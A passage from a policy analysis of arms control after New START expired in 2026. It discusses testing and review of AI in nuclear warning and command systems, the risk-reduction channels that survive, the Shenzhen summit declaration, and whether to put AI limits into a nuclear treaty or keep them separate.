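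A binding clause could require each party to hold such a review every few years and tell the others when it has finished. This would make the duty to maintain safeguards more concrete, since the 1971 accidents agreement leaves the standard to each government. A government would have little reason to appoint a friendly panel and announce a clean result, because a hidden fault in its own arsenal threatens its own country as well. Reviews are much less helpful against deliberate choices, because a panel might find nothing to correct in an automatic launch system that works as its owner intended.

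Shared test standards could make the reviews more comparable. Perry World House points out that the methods for testing commercial AI are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programs. For advice software, Jensen and colleagues suggest repeating every question, shuffling the order of the answers, changing the country, and reporting how often the model's answers stay the same. For warning software, governments could agree on a set of past false alarms, such as those caused by sunlight in 1983 and a Norwegian rocket in 1995. Each government would run the tests at home.

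Passing the tests would not prove that a system was safe. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the version tested. Rare errors are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a system raises a false alarm on no more than 1 day in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 simulated days without a false alarm, which is more than 800 years of operation. The simulation would also have to include the strange conditions that cause real false alarms, and nobody can list them all in advance. A shared standard could catch known mistakes and reveal very unstable software, but no government should treat a pass as evidence about the rarest failures.

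All of these measures depend on agreed definitions. Shanahan distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority over the forces. A ban on AI in the exercise of authority would not cover warning sensors, while a ban on AI in NC3 would cover both them and cyber defence. Negotiators would also need to decide what makes two warning sources "independent", perhaps that they share no sensor, program or training data.

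Negotiators should probably avoid defining "AI." Engineers would disagree about whether a given program qualified, and the definition could be out of date before the agreement entered into force. The agreement could instead specify which officer must give a launch order and which two sources must support a warning, since those requirements apply to any software.

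## After New START: what a new nuclear agreement could carry

Governments could put limits on AI in a separate agreement or in a new treaty on nuclear weapons, but they are not negotiating such a treaty now. The last one, New START, ended on 5 February 2026. Its final years show what happens to notices, inspections and committees when the treaty that supports them fails.

### What ended in February 2026

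New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, whether or not they were in service, so that neither could keep a large reserve. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, *New START at a Glance*, each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. In ten of them, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which the hosts were allowed to cover.

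The treaty also banned interference with the satellites and other equipment that each side used to monitor the other's forces. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) points out that the ban gave both governments some confidence that nobody was attacking their early-warning systems. Without it, analysts who see a warning satellite fail have more reason to suspect an attack. The 1971 accidents agreement only requires the two sides to report such interference. Software that merges warning data would have to interpret the same failure, probably within minutes.

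The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) describes the period after New START as the first since 1972 in which no treaty has capped US and Russian strategic weapons. Alexander Yermakov, a researcher at the Primakov Institute in Moscow, disagrees. The first SALT agreement on offensive missiles expired in 1977 and its successor never entered into force, so binding limits were continuous only from December 1994. Washington and Moscow largely kept to both agreements' limits anyway, and Russia proposed that they do the same with New START's limits after it expired.

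### From suspension to expiry

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped sending data and attending the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, where officials discussed complaints. The United States then withheld its own data, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* recounts.

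New START required Russia to report where its heavy bombers were while Ukraine was attacking Russian bomber bases, apparently with the help of American intelligence. Yermakov calls this requirement the final straw that led Russia to suspend the treaty. His account is a Russian one, but it explains why Moscow, which was already refusing inspections, also stopped sending the notices.

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired, without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good, but his government never formally replied. In January he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." The Russian foreign ministry complained on 4 February that Washington was deliberately ignoring its ideas, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia claims US ignored offers to extend nuclear arms control agreement* (2026).

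The next day Trump rejected an extension and called for experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that little had been lost, since Russia had stopped implementing New START in 2023, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). This is a fair point about inspections and data, but the limits themselves seem to have held. The State Department found no large-scale Russian breach, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

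It is unclear whether the United States and Russia reached an informal understanding. The news site Axios reported that their negotiators had discussed one in Abu Dhabi. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had said on 11 February that Russia would hold its forces steady for now if the United States did the same.

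### What survives

The older risk-reduction measures have their own legal basis, so they did not end with New START.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1963 memorandum and later upgrades | Neither government has announced its closure; recent use is unknown |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 1987 agreement | Open, with far fewer messages than before 2023 |
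| Launch notices | 1988 agreement | Apparently continuing |
| Accidents agreement | 1971 agreement, with no expiry date | Apparently in force; its notices are confidential |

The evidence is best for launch notices. In November 2025, in the third year of Russia's suspension of New START, the United States told Russia in advance about a missile test, according to a Kremlin statement cited by CGTN (2025). On 3 March 2026, the United States carried out its first test since the treaty expired. Russia responded that the notification channels were working, according to C4Defence's *First Statement from Russia on the U.S. Minuteman III Test Launch* (2026).

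That March test also shows how little a launch notice covers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* (2026) reports that the missile was a Minuteman III carrying two test re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on their way down. The 400 Minuteman missiles in service carry one warhead each, but about half could carry three. Russian officers knew from the notice that the launch was not an attack, but they could not learn from it whether the United States was preparing to put more warheads on its missiles. New START's data and inspections would have helped to answer that question.

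Launch notices survived partly because the two governments had agreed to them separately from START, which expired in December 2009. If the notices had existed only in START, negotiators would have had to copy them into New START, and the notices would have ended with that treaty. The Bilateral Consultative Commission had no separate agreement to sustain it and disappeared, as did the commission that had supervised the 1971 accidents agreement.

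But a separate agreement does not guarantee that a channel will be used. Until 2023 the two countries exchanged five or six New START notices a day, by Yermakov's count, which gave the staff at both centres regular practice. In *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, Albertson (2026) proposes keeping a shorter list of notices about the production, movement and elimination of missiles, partly to keep the centres "up and running". Albertson is deputy director of a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, but wrote in a personal capacity.

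A channel for AI incidents would therefore be safer under its own agreement, with no expiry date, even if most of its messages were sent under later treaties. The 1987 centres already work this way. Negotiators should also be careful about which duties they combine in one agreement. If Yermakov is right, one notice that had become dangerous to send in wartime helped end all the others. A duty to report faults in warning software could become just as sensitive, so it would be unwise to make routine launch notices depend on it.

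### The Shenzhen declaration

On 13 November 2026, the White House announced that Trump would bring up cuts in nuclear weapons with Putin and Xi (Hunnicutt and Ward, 2026, *Trump to raise nuclear-arms cuts with Putin, Xi on Thursday*). The three presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first summit of its kind.

Only the last of the four points in their joint declaration is about nuclear weapons. In Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and say that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation. They set no date, agenda or level for it. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented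 summit* (2026).

Trump wants talks on reductions that include China, but he has expressed doubt about cutting American weapons. He told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped their build-up, and he called this "a hard thing" to do. *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* (Abdalla, 2026) reports that after the summit he spoke of "incredible inroads" but again cast doubt on American cuts.

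Xi repeated China's view that the world should eventually prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that he left out the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. The omission may be a small opening, or he may have been avoiding an argument with his guests. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would stay in contact at the working level.

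Russia was the most openly cautious. In *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov says that the summit could become a starting point, but that there are no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among the three. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) also reports his view that it would be rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone, given the new kinds of weapon now appearing. In June he had said that a full dialogue depended on a change in American policy towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026).

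As of early December, the governments do not appear to have announced a first session. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". He points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022, when they also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Those five have had a forum for nuclear talks, the P5 process, since 2010.

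The P5 process has produced little, but its members still meet. Officials from the five countries held an unpublicised session in New York in the week of 5 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). American officials say they have also held quiet talks with China this year about its growing arsenal and an American allegation that it carried out a small nuclear test in 2020. Beijing is evidently willing to discuss some nuclear questions in private, though no formal negotiations have followed.

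The declaration does not mention AI. On the same day in the same city, Trump and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to Trump. The leaders discussed both subjects within hours but did not connect them in any published text.

### What negotiators could attach

Just before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) listed results that would count as progress, several of which directly concern AI. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, had already suggested in *After the New START treaty* that all five recognised nuclear powers could adopt some of the same measures. Albertson and the Council on Foreign Relations focus on saving parts of New START.

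| Measure | Proposed by | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to human control over nuclear use | Nuclear Threat Initiative; Deep Cuts Commission | United States, Russia and China; all five powers |
| Senior-level channel on the nuclear risks of AI | Nuclear Threat Initiative | United States, Russia and China |
| Regular fail-safe reviews that cover AI | Nuclear Threat Initiative | United States, Russia and China, each reviewing its own forces |
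| Better political and military crisis channels | Nuclear Threat Initiative | United States and China |
| Launch notices | Nuclear Threat Initiative; Deep Cuts Commission | United States and China; all five powers |
| No interference with monitoring satellites | Albertson; Council on Foreign Relations | United States and Russia |

None of these measures depends on a limit on warheads. Governments could adopt each of them now by exchanging letters, so attaching them to a treaty would be a tactical choice.

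The rule against interfering with satellites is the closest existing text to a ban on AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command. Washington and Moscow have accepted versions of it in several treaties since 1972, so their lawyers already have agreed wording. A new version could explicitly cover warning satellites and the ground stations and software that process their data. It would apply to an attack by an AI agent as well as one by a laser, though the victim would find it harder to identify who was behind the AI agent.

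### The case for using a treaty

The practical argument for adding crisis hotlines and AI limits to a nuclear treaty is that the treaty provides people and procedures for working on them. Its delegations include officers who understand missiles and warning systems, and a treaty commission can discuss awkward technical questions in private for years after signing, as the SALT commission did with the accidents agreement. The AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing, which grew out of trade talks, has no comparable body.

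Arms-control expertise is also getting scarcer. The Federation of American Scientists reports funding cuts at the State Department and at the American agency responsible for nuclear security. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that experienced negotiators used to train the next generation but no longer do. A government that can assemble only one good team may prefer to have it negotiate both subjects.

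A nuclear treaty also allows countries to trade larger concessions than they could in an agreement about AI alone. Russia could more easily promise to give up automatic launch if the same treaty limited the forces that could carry out a surprise attack on its leaders and missiles. Limits on missile defence would also help, because Russia would need fewer surviving missiles to retaliate. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States could offer to restrict the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, in return for Chinese concessions.

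The next treaty, however, may provide fewer verification measures to build on than New START did. The Federation thinks it implausible that the two countries will resume inspecting each other's bases soon. It describes a substitute in which each country helps the other count its launchers and bombers by satellite. That might work for missiles in silos, but satellites cannot show whether an officer or a program approves a launch order.

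### The case for keeping AI measures separate

Nuclear arms treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. New START took almost a year to negotiate, according to Albertson, even though both sides wanted a treaty and had START as a model. Over the next fifteen years, they failed to agree on a successor. A treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The Senate never approved the second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, so a clause on accidents in that treaty would have had no legal force. The 1971 accidents agreement took effect the day it was signed because Nixon had not held it back for the rest of SALT.

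American demands would make a new treaty even harder to reach. The Trump administration wants one that covers every Russian nuclear weapon and also deals with China's build-up. Albertson warns that making Chinese participation a precondition would probably end the effort at the start. Trump has been inconsistent on this point. In January he told the New York Times that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. Any AI measures in the treaty would have to wait while Washington decided whether to insist on including China.

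Linkage is the more serious danger. For decades, American and Soviet or Russian negotiators mostly kept nuclear talks separate from other disputes, a practice diplomats call compartmentalisation. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this is probably no longer possible. In 2023 Ryabkov rejected it as a way for Washington to pick the topics it cared about and ignore Moscow's. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 because of arms sales to Taiwan. In early 2026, Beijing privately warned that another sale, worth about $20 billion, could derail Trump's visit, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

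China's suspension of talks in 2024 does not quite support keeping modest measures out of arms-control treaties, although it is often cited as a reason to do so. No treaty was under negotiation at the time, and the suspended talks were already a modest exchange. A separate AI agreement would avoid delays over warhead limits, but either government could still suspend talks on it for a reason like China's.

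Measures already in operation have proved harder to use as leverage in other disputes. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine but kept exchanging launch notices, and India and Pakistan kept exchanging lists of their nuclear facilities after fighting each other. But New START was also in operation when Russia suspended it, so being in operation mainly protects measures that require little of either side and reveal little that would be useful in wartime. This favours concluding simple measures quickly, while relations are good enough, rather than holding them back as concessions in a larger deal.

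Launch notices, tests of a crisis line and a promise to acknowledge messages would gain almost nothing from a treaty, and waiting for one could delay them by years. A verified ban on automatic launch has more to gain from a treaty, because a government that wants the option will probably demand something substantial for giving it up. The rule on satellites could be agreed with or without a treaty. Albertson would settle it at once in a meeting of officials, which seems sensible while both countries are replacing their warning and command systems.

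### Starting from AI

Perry World House argues that concern about military AI has produced momentum for cooperation, which has already reduced nuclear risks a little outside traditional arms-control formats. Advocates usually expect nuclear diplomacy to help governments manage AI instead. Perry World House also thinks there may be more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons meet than elsewhere in either field, and has started a project to look for measures that Washington and Beijing might both accept.

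Much of the appeal of including AI comes from China's position. In nuclear talks, Beijing can say that its arsenal is too small to limit. The Pentagon estimates it in the low 600s, while New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. China cannot make that argument about AI, where it and the United States are the two leading powers, and it may find it easier to accept talks in which it is an equal. The 2024 Lima statement on human control and the September 2026 incident channel give this some support, since both came while formal nuclear arms-control talks were suspended.

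But these results, a sentence and an undefined channel, are modest. AI cooperation has so far helped governments make statements about nuclear weapons that require little of them, and it has not yet produced a measure that either side could verify. Perry World House accepts that the usual difficulties remain, including domestic opposition and the difficulty of making promises a rival can believe. AI also adds disputes of its own, since Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China and Beijing objects.

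The larger gap is that an arrangement from the US-China dialogue on AI would leave out Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Russia is not a leading AI power, and it voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The surviving nuclear channels are still the more promising place to start with Russia.

Launch notices would be a good test of the reverse route with China. China tested another missile over the Pacific in July 2026, and the United States still has no agreement entitling it to a warning. American officials have asked for notices as a step in arms control. They could instead ask for them as a safeguard against faulty warning software and negotiate them in the AI dialogue. Each notice would contain the same facts, so worries about secrecy would remain. But China already sends such notices to Russia, which suggests that it objects less to sharing the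 information than to who would receive it and what they might ask for next.
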